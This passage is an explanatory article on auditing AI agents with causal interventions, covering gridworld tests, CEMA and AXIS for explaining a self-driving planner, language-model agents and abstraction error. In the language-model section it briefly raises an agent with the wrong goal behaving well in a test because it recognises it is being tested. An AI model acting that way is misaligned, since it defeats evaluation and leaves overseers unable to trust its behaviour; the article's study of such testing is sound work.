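| Goes right, given that the pill is on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left under do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right under do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent B goes to the pill wherever it is. Agent A reaches it only about half the time when the floor no longer indicates where the pill is. When the researchers changed the floor instead, A went to the side that floor normally signals 99.6% and 98.7% of the time, while B's choices stayed close to evenly split (51.5% and 49.7%).

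The published table lists those last figures for grass on the left and sand on the right, the reverse of the pairing in the text, so one of the two must have its labels swapped. The conclusion about agent A is the same either way, but anyone trying to reproduce the table from the text would expect A's figures to be close to zero.

The repeated 0.996 probably means the agent never failed. The researchers estimate probabilities from a flat prior, which for a two-valued outcome amounts to adding one imaginary success and one failure to the count. A thousand rollouts spread over four mazes give about 250 each, and an agent that succeeds in all 250 gets an estimated success probability of 251/252, or 0.996.

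### The adjustment formula

The first and third rows of the table come from two formulas that differ only in their last term. The first describes observation:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

The second, which Pearl calls the adjustment formula, describes intervention:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

Both sums average the agent's chance of going left over the two floors, sand and grass, with the pill on the left. When an analyst only observes that the pill is on the left, the floor must be sand, so sand gets all the weight. When the analyst places the pill there, its position gives no information about the floor, so sand and grass each keep their usual weight of about one half.

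For agent A, observation gives 1 × 0.996. Intervention gives roughly ½ × 0.996 plus ½ × a value near 0, because A hardly ever goes left on grass. Judging by the published values of 0.536 and 0.473, sand was probably slightly more common than grass in the sample. With an even split, A's success on grass alone would contribute ½ × 0.987 = 0.494 to the second value, which is already more than 0.473.

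The formula includes the probability that the agent goes left when the floor is grass and the pill is on the left. The original mazes never combine these two conditions, so this probability can't be estimated from recordings of the agent in them, however many there are. This violates positivity, the condition that every value of the confounding variable must sometimes occur with every value of the cause.

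An analyst might not notice the gap, because the flat prior fills it. When there are no trials, the prior's two imaginary trials give a probability of one half, and the formula returns ½ × 0.996 + ½ × ½, or about 0.75, for both agents. This looks like a finding, but the second term rests on no evidence. The analyst can solve the problem by using the simulator to create the missing mazes.

Once the analyst moves the pill at random, the formula is hardly needed. The two floors are then about equally common among trials with the pill on the left, so counting how often the agent goes left in those trials gives the same answer. The formula is more useful for logs in which every combination occurs but some are rare. Even then, it gives the right answer only if the floor is the only thing that needs adjusting for, which the analyst has to assume.

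Moving the pill shows that A is not following it, but not what A follows instead. The researchers tested the floor because they had already thought of it as a possible factor, and they say finding the confounding factor can be much harder than finding that something is wrong.

### Where an agent keeps a memory

In a second maze, the starting tile indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end, left for grass and right for sand. The agent sees no further than one tile away, so it can't see the cue when it has to turn. Only one of the two agents has an internal memory layer, but the other still reaches the correct end in 99.0% of episodes that start with grass and 97.7% of those that start with sand.

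Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without a memory layer was using its position to keep track of whether it had seen grass or sand. It could walk along the left wall after seeing grass and the right wall after seeing sand, then turn towards whichever wall was beside it. Both agents take these direct routes, so they look the same in ordinary runs. The researchers therefore pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor and let it carry on.

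The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time after either cue, while the agent without memory did so 10.7% of the time after grass and 0.4% of the time after sand.

In the SCM, arrows run from the cue to the agent's position and from its position to the final turn. The hypothesis is that another arrow runs directly from the cue to the turn. The push fixes the position, so if the cue still affects the turn, it must do so by another route. For the first agent, that route is presumably its memory layer. But the test rules out only position as the route. An agent that left itself some other sign of the cue, for example by moving an object, would also pass. This matters little in a bare maze but could matter in a cluttered warehouse.

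A similar test shows how a high average can hide a weakness. One agent learned to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. It succeeded in 96.5% of ordinary test episodes, because the reward was in the south in those episodes too. When the researchers moved the reward, its success rate was 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. An agent trained with rewards all over the room succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in every part. The causal graph has only one arrow, from the reward's location to success, so it adds little to the advice to test an agent with rewards in all four parts of the room.

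### Leader and imitator

The cases so far assume that the analyst knows which variables cause which. In another case, a red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One picks its direction at random and the other usually copies it, and the analyst has to determine which agent leads.

Two causal graphs fit the observed moves of the blue and red agents. The joint probability of the moves is P(B) × P(R | B) if blue leads and P(R) × P(B | R) if red leads. These expressions are equal, so further observation can't favour either graph, and the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5.

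Déletang and colleagues then forced the red agent to step left. If blue leads, it ignores this and goes left half the time. If red leads, blue copies it, which the published figures imply happens about 89% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

- Blue steps left: P(blue leads) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36
- Blue steps right: P(blue leads) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82

The published values are 0.361 and 0.823. A step to the left is weaker evidence because a leader would often have gone left anyway, but the analyst can repeat the push. If blue followed five times in a row, the probability that it leads would fall to about 0.05.

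The calculation assumes that one of the two agents leads. If both were instead copying a light at the end of the corridor, forcing red to the left would have no effect on blue, and after enough repetitions the analyst would become confident that blue leads. The analyst would reach this wrong conclusion because the experiment only compares the graphs on the list, and none of them includes the light.

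### The key and the door

A cause can affect an outcome by several routes, and sometimes the route matters. In one example, a room contains a key and a door with a reward behind it. The door starts either open or closed. Agent A trained in both kinds of room. Agent B trained only in rooms with a closed door, and it fetches the key even when the door is open. Both agents nearly always get the reward (0.977 for A and 0.991 for B), so their success does not show whether either one responds to the state of the door.

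The effect of the door on the reward that runs through the agent's fetching of the key is a path-specific effect. Déletang and colleagues calculate it by chaining two interventions:

f(door) = Σ P(reward | do(key = k)) × P(key = k | do(door))

The sum runs over fetching and not fetching the key. For agent A it gives:

- door closed: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- door open: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

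The difference is 0.234. For agent B it is 0.001, because B fetches the key 0.998 of the time when the door is closed and 0.996 of the time when it is open.

Agent A's success rate when the door is open is 0.995, not 0.744. The formula gives the lower number because it uses 0.497 as the chance of reward without the key. That figure averages over rooms with an open door, where A doesn't need the key, and rooms with a closed door, where it does. Calculated separately for each kind of room, the effect through the key is roughly 0.47 with the door closed and close to zero with it open, and 0.234 is about the average of the two.

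The first link in the chain is better evidence on the researchers' question than the combined figure. Agent A fetches the key almost always when the door is closed and about half the time when it is open, so its behaviour depends on the door, unlike B's. A is described as appearing to fetch the key only when the door is closed, which does not fully match these results. When the door is open, A may be walking over the key on its way there.

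The figures may also depend on how the analyst implemented do(key = no). An agent that always had a key in view during training might behave differently if the key is removed from the room than if the agent is steered around it.

### Without a simulator

An auditor who has the agent, the simulator and the seed can rerun any of these tests. In the gated-room case, Déletang and colleagues consider an analyst who has only a recording, perhaps because the agent acts in the real world or because its owner restricts access.

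Two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and one of two gates opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the left gate and takes the red pill. An analyst with a simulator could test whether it would also have taken a red pill if the right gate had opened, by rewinding, opening that gate instead and watching what the agent does.

Without one, the researchers assumed two equally common types of agent, one that loves red pills and one that loves green. They trained an agent of each type to find out how reliably it takes its favourite colour. The answer follows the three steps for counterfactuals. Given that the agent took the red pill, it is a red-lover with probability 0.996. The analyst then changes the gate in the model and recomputes. The agent would take red again if it is a red-lover acting normally or a green-lover making a second mistake, so the probability is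 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992, which matches the published figure.

The answer of 0.992 depends heavily on the list of agent types. Suppose a third type takes whichever pill is nearest, and the nearest pill is red in the left room and green in the right. If the three types are equally common, the recording fits the red-lover and the nearest-pill agent equally well, and the answer drops to about 0.5.

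Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals "do not make empirically verifiable claims" and are meaningful only if the analyst has a suitable population of similar agents to compare with. An auditor could check the arithmetic and test the two reference agents, but it would still be debatable whether the unknown agent belongs to either type.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal world model that is an SCM, and derives general bounds on what an observer can infer about the agent's decisions. Within those bounds, more than one prediction fits everything the observer has seen.

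### Letting a program choose the experiments

Déletang and colleagues say the main difficulty of their method is choosing hypotheses and experiments, which takes ingenuity and a lot of labour. They could not say how to automate it. They also report the number of rollouts without confidence intervals, and warn that this could lead an analyst to underestimate the chance of failure. For example, an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes on average has a 37% chance of completing a thousand rollouts without failing.

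*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that questions an agent automatically. The program places the agent in a chosen state in a simulator, gives it a short plan, and records how many steps the agent completed and the state at the end. The user supplies a vocabulary of simple facts, such as whether a truck is at a given location, and the agent supplies a list of its actions. The program uses the results to work out what must be true before each action can succeed and what the action changes.

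In Verma and Srivastava's example, a delivery robot has handled only blue crates. A program that learned from recordings might conclude that the robot can deliver only blue crates, whereas one that runs its own experiments can try another colour. They prove that the learned model contains exactly the causal relationships in the agent's true model. The proof requires a deterministic, fully observable setting that does not change over time, and a vocabulary that can express the true model. In ten standard planning problems, their program needed 17 to 535 queries.

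However, these models describe only what the agent can do. The program tells the agent which plan to carry out, so the agent never makes a choice. A robot that can deliver red crates may still leave them all until last, and the learned model would not show this.

In the main version, the answer to a query is the outcome of a simulated run. The paper also discusses queries in which the agent reports which condition caused an action to fail. Fewer of these queries would be needed, but an auditor would have to trust the agent's report.

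*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) looks for the kind of mistake that agent A made in the grass-sand maze. The program changes one feature of a situation at a time and runs the agent from there. If the agent does poorly, it may have been relying on the wrong feature, or the change may have made the task impossible. To tell these apart, the program also trains alternative policies with certain features hidden. If one of them succeeds where the agent fails, the task was possible, and the program flags the situation.

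In one test, a taxi had to take a passenger to a stated destination. The researchers added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, and trained a policy to rely on the description. The program examined 16 situations, with about nine altered versions of each, and flagged four of the situations, all of them drop-offs, when the destination matters. In a traffic task, it flagged a policy that copied the car in front and ran a red light when that car did. When the researchers retrained both policies to use the right features, the program flagged nothing.

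As in the DeepMind cases, the researchers had planted the faults. They also narrowed the search by hand, training policies for four of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi's five features. A person still had to inspect the flagged situations and decide which features the agent should use there.

The program's choice of situations is another weakness. To save effort, it examines only situations that the agent values more highly than any it could reach in one step, such as being about to drop off a passenger. Gajcin and Dusparic justify concentrating on critical moments with the example of a car in a near-collision. But an agent is unlikely to value a near-collision highly, so the program would probably skip it.

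### Video games and robots

Researchers have since applied such tests to agents without deliberately introduced flaws. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) alter Atari games by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle to judge where the ball is. Maps of the screen areas that influence the agent do not reveal this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. In one altered version, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is as easy to see as before, so a player who watches it should do no worse.

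Most of the alterations make the game simpler, because an agent that fails at a harder game may still have had good reasons for its earlier moves. As a check, human players tried 15 of the games, and their scores rose on 13 after the change. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard neural-network agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The Pong result is good evidence about what the agent was using, since the alteration targets one suspected cue. A drop in score elsewhere is harder to interpret. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and one alteration stops all the cars. An agent that fails there has not learned a simple rule of avoiding cars. But it may be failing because a road full of stationary cars looks unlike anything in its training, and the score alone is not enough to identify the feature responsible.

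The same concern applies to robots that take camera images and written instructions as input. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses altered views of a task to measure how much a policy relies on visual shortcuts and presents a training method that reduces this reliance.

### Language-model agents

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the key and the door with a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the agent. The model sees the whole grid as text and chooses one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its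 suboptimal moves were towards the key.

This agent falls somewhere between the two agents in the DeepMind case. It responds to whether there is a door, but the key also attracts it when there is no door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The experiment did not vary the model's training, so this remains a conjecture.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one of them past a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This may reflect a preference for the key or for that side of the grid. The researchers also ran the grid without the key and report that the routes differed considerably between the two versions. They don't report how often the model took the same path without the key, which is the figure needed for comparison.

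They also argue that behaviour alone is not enough to determine an agent's goal. A failure may come from lack of ability, and an agent with the wrong goal could behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. The grass-sand maze tests did not have to account for an agent that might recognise that it was being tested.

Online shopping has a problem much like the grass and sand, because a product's price, rating and description tend to vary together. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models choose between pairs of products, using a program that rewrites web pages before the agent sees them. With ordinary pairs, GPT-5 was 24.5 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper. With pairs that had equal ratings, the effect rose to 75.5 points. When the researchers rewrote the pages to make the prices equal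 too, the preference for the product that had been cheaper disappeared.

That last step corresponds to moving the pill. The product that had been cheaper kept its name and description, so an agent responding to some other sign of a cheap product should still have preferred it. Price effects largely disappeared in the other models too, which is strong evidence that the agents were responding to the displayed price.

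The results may hold only under the conditions tested. When Cherep and colleagues told an agent what its user cared about, such as a tight budget, that preference largely overrode the other influences on its choices. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models as agents that operate a screen and found that reasoning made them less susceptible to default options but more susceptible to social cues. An auditor would therefore need to test the agent with the same instructions and reasoning settings it uses in deployment.

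Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, also use randomised interventions, but to estimate how much checks such as verification help. They add these checks at random points in an agent's run. An operator can use the estimates to decide when a check is worth running, but they don't explain why the agent made the choice being checked.

Déletang and colleagues did not know how to automate the search for hypotheses, but it is now partly automated for language models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use one model to investigate another. The investigating model picks an unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In the evaluation data, it collects 30 responses to each version of the prompt. Most of the prompts come from ordinary chatbot conversations, and about 9% are records of agents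 at work.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not describe what they did. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. A complete investigation costs about one to two dollars.

The researchers also use a model to filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift with any small change of wording. They still expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. Anyone who can run the same model can measure those effects again.

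## Explaining a self-driving car by simulation, without a causal graph

Moving the reward pill in a maze tests a guess somebody has already made. In traffic there may be dozens of candidate causes, because every nearby vehicle has its own speed, acceleration and route. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that looks for causes without a causal graph or a hypothesis chosen in advance. CEMA simulates many ways a drive could have continued and ranks features of the traffic by how strongly they correlate with the car's decision.

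### Three objections to a fixed graph

Gyevnar and colleagues give three reasons for not writing an SCM of the traffic. An SCM that included every relevant influence of states, actions and rewards would be hard for a passenger to understand, and it could grow too large to compute with. Because traffic keeps changing, someone might also have to rebuild it every few moments. They note that earlier work, such as the StarCraft II graph, had used SCMs only for simpler systems with a single agent.

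These objections apply only to causal summaries that a person can read. A traffic simulator computes each vehicle's next position from the current state and some random draws, so its code is an SCM in the same sense as the gridworld simulator's. CEMA looks for causes in the output of this large model without trying to make the model itself readable. It needs only a forward model, which is a program that can generate possible continuations of a given traffic situation.

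### Sampling a hundred futures

In the experiments, a planner called IGP2 drives a simulated car. The planner estimates where other vehicles are heading from their movements so far. It then tests sequences of manoeuvres against randomly drawn routes for those vehicles and favours sequences that earn more reward. The reward depends on the time to the destination, collisions, acceleration and whether the car reaches its goal.

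In the main example, vehicle 1 cuts in front of the car and begins to slow down before a junction. The car moves into the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA answers in four steps:

1. Roll the traffic back to a moment before the lane change, so that the decision is open again.
2. Simulate 100 futures from there. In each, the forward model draws a goal and a route for every other vehicle, and the planner chooses the car's manoeuvres.
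3. Mark each future 1 if it contains the lane change and 0 if it does not, and record the rewards.
4. Compare the two groups of futures.

The comparison produces two kinds of explanation. A "teleological" explanation gives the purpose of the action. To find it, CEMA averages each reward component over the futures with the lane change and subtracts the average over the futures without it. The component with the largest difference comes first.

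A "mechanistic" explanation refers to what the vehicles were doing. CEMA describes each future by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 decelerates, and fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the future contains the lane change:

P(lane change) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A large positive weight w means that lane changes are more common in futures with that feature, when the other features are equal. CEMA reports the features with the largest weights as causes.

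For mechanistic explanations, CEMA rolls time back further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that the futures also differ in what led up to the lane change. It fits one regression to the period before the lane change starts and another to the period from then on, because a feature could favour the lane change early and count against it later.

The method needs futures of both kinds, but the planner often gives some routes a probability close to zero. CEMA therefore smooths the planner's probabilities. If a vehicle has d possible routes, a route with probability θ gets the new probability (θ + α) / (1 + dα), with α set to 0.1. For two routes with probabilities 1 and 0, the new values are about 0.92 and 0.08, so roughly 8 of the 100 futures will contain the route with an original probability of 0.

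### The passenger's questions

CEMA first tells the passenger that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. When the passenger asks why, it answers that vehicle 1 will be slower than the car. When asked why vehicle 1 will be slower, it answers that vehicle 1 "will decelerate and turn right". The passenger then asks what would have happened if vehicle 1 had not changed lanes earlier, and CEMA answers that the car would have gone straight.

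The first three answers come from one set of results, in which every weight concerns the car's lane change. The analysis doesn't measure what makes vehicle 1 slow. Deceleration does make a vehicle slower, but here the link between them comes from the order of the questions, which makes the answers sound like a chain of causes.

CEMA answers the "what if" question by searching sampled futures for one in which vehicle 1 stayed in its lane and reporting what the self-driving car did there. It selects a matching case, like picking the robot's "deliver" entries from a log, rather than forcing vehicle 1 to stay in its lane.

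### Tests in simulation

The researchers tested CEMA on four scenarios, including a roundabout and a junction where another driver stops to let the car merge. In all four, they report, the causes it picked agreed with expert explanations. The comparison is not fully independent, because the expert explanations come from the paper that introduced the planner, and two of that paper's authors, Gyevnar and Albrecht, also worked on CEMA. The agreement is also a matter of judgement, with no numerical score.

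One test of whether irrelevant traffic would affect CEMA's rankings widened the road in the lane-change scenario and increased the number of vehicles to 20. This gave 180 features, and CEMA still ranked the same causes highest. That is a good result, especially since the paper states that every query used 100 futures. With more features than futures, many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. But most of the extra vehicles had nothing to do with the lane change, and a feature that varies at random is easier to rule out than one that usually accompanies the real cause.

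The ranking was also stable when the researchers varied the number of sampled futures from 5 to 100, drawing each sample size 50 times. The weights changed little when they raised α in steps from 0 to about 32, a value at which two routes with original probabilities of 1 and 0 become almost equally likely. So the explanation does not depend much on which futures are sampled or on how confident the planner's predictions are. These tests do not cover predictions that are confidently wrong, or a forward model that leaves out a pedestrian.

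### What people thought of the explanations

To collect human explanations for comparison, Gyevnar and colleagues showed 54 people animated videos of the scenarios and asked them to explain the car's behaviour. They chose 25 of the best answers for each of the four scenarios. A larger collection, with 1,308 explanations of 14 scenarios, is public as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) later analysed these data and reports that people often explain a self-driving car by its goals and beliefs, much as they would a human driver. This supports CEMA's decision to offer purposes as well as mechanisms, though it is evidence about the people who receive explanations and not about the planner.

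In a second study, 200 people rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones from 1 to 5. Half of the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that they came from the car. Overall, human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21).

The paper's text says that CEMA's explanations did significantly better when they were not highlighted. Its table of coefficients, read with the reference categories that the paper specifies, implies the opposite. For people with no experience of automated driving, the fitted averages are:

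| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's highlighted | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Not highlighted | 3.09 | 3.10 |

On this reading, people who did not know the source rated the two kinds of explanation equally, and CEMA's small advantage came from the label. Equal ratings would still be a respectable result for CEMA, because the human explanations were hand-picked.

The researchers also asked participants nine questions about trust in self-driving cars. Half of the participants answered before reading the explanations and the other half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards scored 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale (p = 0.03), but they had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also tended to trust the cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because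 they already trusted the cars. Neither the ratings nor the trust scores could show whether an explanation was correct, because participants could not see how the planner had made its decision.

### Association in simulated traffic

CEMA generates futures with its unmodified forward model and never applies the do-operator to a single variable. The weights describe which features accompany lane changes in those futures.

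This is better evidence than a correlation in a log of real driving, because the forward model draws vehicle 1's route at random, much as the gridworld researchers did with the pill's position. If the draws for different vehicles are independent, comparing futures where vehicle 1 turns off with futures where it goes straight is close to an experiment on its route. But CEMA's explanations refer to features, and a single route determines several features at once.

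Suppose vehicle 1 decelerates in exactly those futures in which it turns right. Weights of 2 for decelerating and 0 for turning then give the same predictions as weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The regression cannot distinguish between these weightings, even with more futures of the same kind. But the explanations differ, because if the car responds to the deceleration, it would also overtake a vehicle that slowed down and then drove straight on. Vehicle 1 has also not yet turned when the car changes lanes, so the turn itself can't have caused the lane change. The planner's prediction of the turn could have caused it, but CEMA's features do not include predictions.

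Some features may also be effects of the action. "Slower than us" compares vehicle 1's speed with the car's, averaged from the start of the lane change onwards. The car has to slow down if it stays behind vehicle 1, but it can keep its speed if it changes lanes. The lane change is therefore partly why vehicle 1 is "slower than us" more often in futures where the car changes lanes.

The purposes have a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues model the difference in average rewards on the average treatment effect in a randomised trial. In a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, but here the planner decides when to change lanes. Imagine that the car can wait to see what vehicle 1 does, and that the journey times are as follows:

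| | Vehicle 1 slows (50 futures) | Vehicle 1 keeps its speed (50 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Car changes lanes | 20 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Car stays in lane | 26 seconds | 17 seconds |

A sensible planner changes lanes only when vehicle 1 slows. The futures with a lane change then take 20 seconds on average and those without take 17, so CEMA would report that changing lanes adds 3 seconds. But forcing the car to change lanes in all 100 futures would give an average of 19 seconds, and forcing it to stay in its lane would give 21.5. Changing lanes therefore saves 2.5 seconds on average, and 6 seconds in the futures where the planner chose it.

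CEMA reduces this problem by rolling back only to the moment before the action when it looks for the action's purpose. All the simulated futures then share the same traffic up to that point, and in the researchers' example CEMA does find that the lane change saves time. The error can return if the car delays its choice and the traffic develops differently in the meantime.

### How people single out a cause

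The case for CEMA is that it imitates how people pick causes. It ranks causes using the counterfactual effect size model. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) tested this model as an account of why people call lightning, rather than oxygen, the cause of a forest fire, although the fire needed both. According to the model, people imagine other ways the event could have gone, favouring possibilities that are likely and close to what happened. They then judge a cause by how strongly it influences the outcome across those possibilities.

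One of their examples is a game in which Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both balls are coloured. In the first box, one ball in ten is green, and in the second, four in ten are blue. She draws green and blue, and wins. In each imagined replay, the model keeps each actual draw with probability s and otherwise draws again. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73, so Alice gets green in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 76% of the replays and blue in 84%. The correlation with winning is about 0.75 for the green ball and 0.58 for the blue one, so the model predicts that people will call the green ball more of a cause.

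This is a good reason to rank causes by a statistic computed over simulated worlds, but it does not justify treating whatever ranks highest as a cause. Quillien and Lucas restrict their theory to people who already know how the system works and only have to decide which of its causes to mention. CEMA uses its weights both to identify causes and to choose which ones to mention.

The model also defines the strength of a cause as the average effect of intervening on it. This equals the correlation only if there is no confounding. Alice's game has none, because the two draws are independent. Vehicle 1's deceleration and turn are not independent, because both follow from its route. Quillien and Lucas say they looked only at unconfounded cases, with one exception.

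A newer experiment also suggests that the psychology is less settled for more complicated systems. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice influence one another, with one hormone acting on another through a third. They compared several models of how people imagine alternatives, all of which used the effect size model to select causes. None predicted the full range of the students' judgements.

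### Forcing one variable in the same simulator

CEMA's simulator could also run the experiment that its weights only approximate. An analyst would run each of the 100 starting points twice with the same random draws, once forcing vehicle 1 to slow down and once forcing it to keep its speed. The difference in how often the car changes lanes is the average effect of do(vehicle 1 slows), which is also closer to what the psychological model defines. To separate slowing from turning, the analyst could make vehicle 1 slow down and then go straight.

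But testing 180 features this way would take 36,000 runs, while CEMA ranks all of them from a single set of 100. A reasonable compromise would be to use the regression to pick a few candidate causes and then check those with forced runs.

Some of the same researchers have since built AXIS, a system that performs such interventions (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). A language model chooses each intervention. It can remove a vehicle, add one, or force a vehicle to carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time. The simulator runs the scene with that change, and the language model reads the result. After up to ten rounds, the language model writes an explanation.

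The 2025 preprint of the paper, by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, includes explanations of the same kind of lane change. One, from the model DeepSeek-R1, cites two interventions: the car stayed in its lane when the simulator prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre, and it had nothing to avoid when vehicle 1 was absent. Another, from DeepSeek-V3, reports that the car had to slow down significantly when the simulator forced it to stay in its lane. Establishing a purpose requires this second kind of comparison, because the simulator, not the planner, determined what the car did.

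The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged each explanation by comparing it with one the researchers had written. Correctness scores were higher with AXIS for all five models, rising from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 for o4-mini, for example. But the researchers reported AXIS's best-scoring round for each question and didn't select the comparison explanations this way, so some of the gain may come from having several attempts.

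In the AXIS evaluation, the judge also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and its next action. Without any explanation, it got 56% of goals and 53% of actions right. AXIS raised goal accuracy to 73% with two of the models, but with DeepSeek-R1 goal and action accuracy were both 50%. The standard errors on the AXIS figures are about 10 percentage points, so few of these differences are clear.

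An auditor need not rely on such scores, because each intervention in AXIS is a short command that anyone with the simulator can rerun to see whether the car stays in its lane. The auditor should also try interventions that the language model skipped, since the researchers found that the models sometimes settled on an answer too early or gave too much weight to the latest result.

### What people still have to choose

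CEMA has no causal graph, but it still uses a list of variables that people wrote. For each vehicle, the list covers acceleration, speed relative to the car, whether it stops, and its main manoeuvre. The researchers also define the manoeuvres, the components of the reward, and thresholds such as how much a vehicle's speed must change to count as decelerating. They translate each question into code by hand. AXIS accepts questions in ordinary language, but its interventions still use manoeuvres that someone defined beforehand.

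The list has no entry for the distance between two vehicles. If the planner changed lanes because the gap ahead had shrunk to a few metres, CEMA could report only a feature correlated with the small gap, such as vehicle 1's deceleration. Gyevnar and colleagues say that any automatic system for explaining decisions to ordinary users needs hand-designed features of this kind, and that CEMA's ranking works with any list. An auditor can therefore add the gap to the list and rerun the analysis with the public code, which runs on an ordinary computer.

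The forward model is harder to check. In these experiments it relies on the planner's own predictions, so if the planner wrongly predicts where vehicle 1 is heading, the simulated futures contain the same error. That may be acceptable for explaining the planner's choice, which depended on those predictions. But an investigator who wants to know what would have happened on the road needs a model of the other drivers that does not come from the car.

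## When the equations and the simulator give the same answer

A do-question about an agent can be answered by re-evaluating a causal summary or by running a simulator, and the two answers may differ. Déletang and colleagues compared them case by case for their gridworld agents. A general comparison needs a definition of agreement between two models and a way to measure how far they fall short of it.

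### The robot on a steep street

In the delivery robot's equations, a trip needs 10 units of energy per unit of distance. Suppose an engineer builds a simulator of the town in which the only street at distance 2 climbs steeply, so a trip there needs 50 units. With the battery at 50 units, the engineer sends the robot orders at distances 1 to 4 and lets the robot's software decide.

| Distance | Energy needed (equations) | Action (equations) | Energy needed (simulator) | Action (simulator) |
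|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | deliver | 10 | deliver |
| 2 | 20 | deliver | 50 | recharge |
| 3 | 30 | deliver | 30 | deliver |
| 4 | 40 | recharge | 40 | recharge |

The equations and the simulator disagree about one of the four interventions. The abstraction error is the average disagreement over a chosen set of interventions:

abstraction error = Σ w(i) × d(i)

Here w(i) is the weight of intervention i, and d(i) is the disagreement about its result. If each distance has a weight of 1/4, and d is 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match, the error is 0.25. A summary that agrees with the simulator on every intervention in a set is interventionally consistent with it over that set. The robot's equations are interventionally consistent over distances 1, 3 and 4. If all the robot's customers so far have lived at those distances, the equations fit its log perfectly.

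The error depends heavily on the choice of interventions. At distances 5 to 10 the robot recharges in both models, so adding those six tests lowers the error to 0.1, even though the robot and the equations are unchanged. If half the customers live at distance 2 and the weights reflect this, the error is 0.5.

*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) defines abstraction error as a weighted average because policymakers care about some interventions more than others. It notes that an earlier definition, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses the largest disagreement instead. For the robot, the largest disagreement is 1, and adding easy tests will not lower it. An auditor who does not control the weights should therefore ask for the largest disagreement as well as the average.

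If there are too many interventions to run, the auditor can test a random sample. Suppose a summary is wrong about 1 intervention in 20. The chance that 60 random tests all agree is then 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So if all 60 agree, that is good evidence that the summary's overall error rate is below 1 in 20, but much weaker evidence about any particular street.

### Intervening before or after summarising

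The robot's distance and action appear in both models, so comparing them is easy. Usually the simulator contains far more detail than the summary. The main case in the paper by Dyer and colleagues is an agent-based model, a program that simulates many individuals who each follow their own rules. It represents an epidemic on a square grid, with one person in each cell. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and three rules apply at every step:

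- A susceptible person with k infected neighbours, out of the four adjacent cells, becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.
- An infected person recovers with probability β.
- A recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

With α = 0.2 and two infected neighbours, for example, the chance of infection is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

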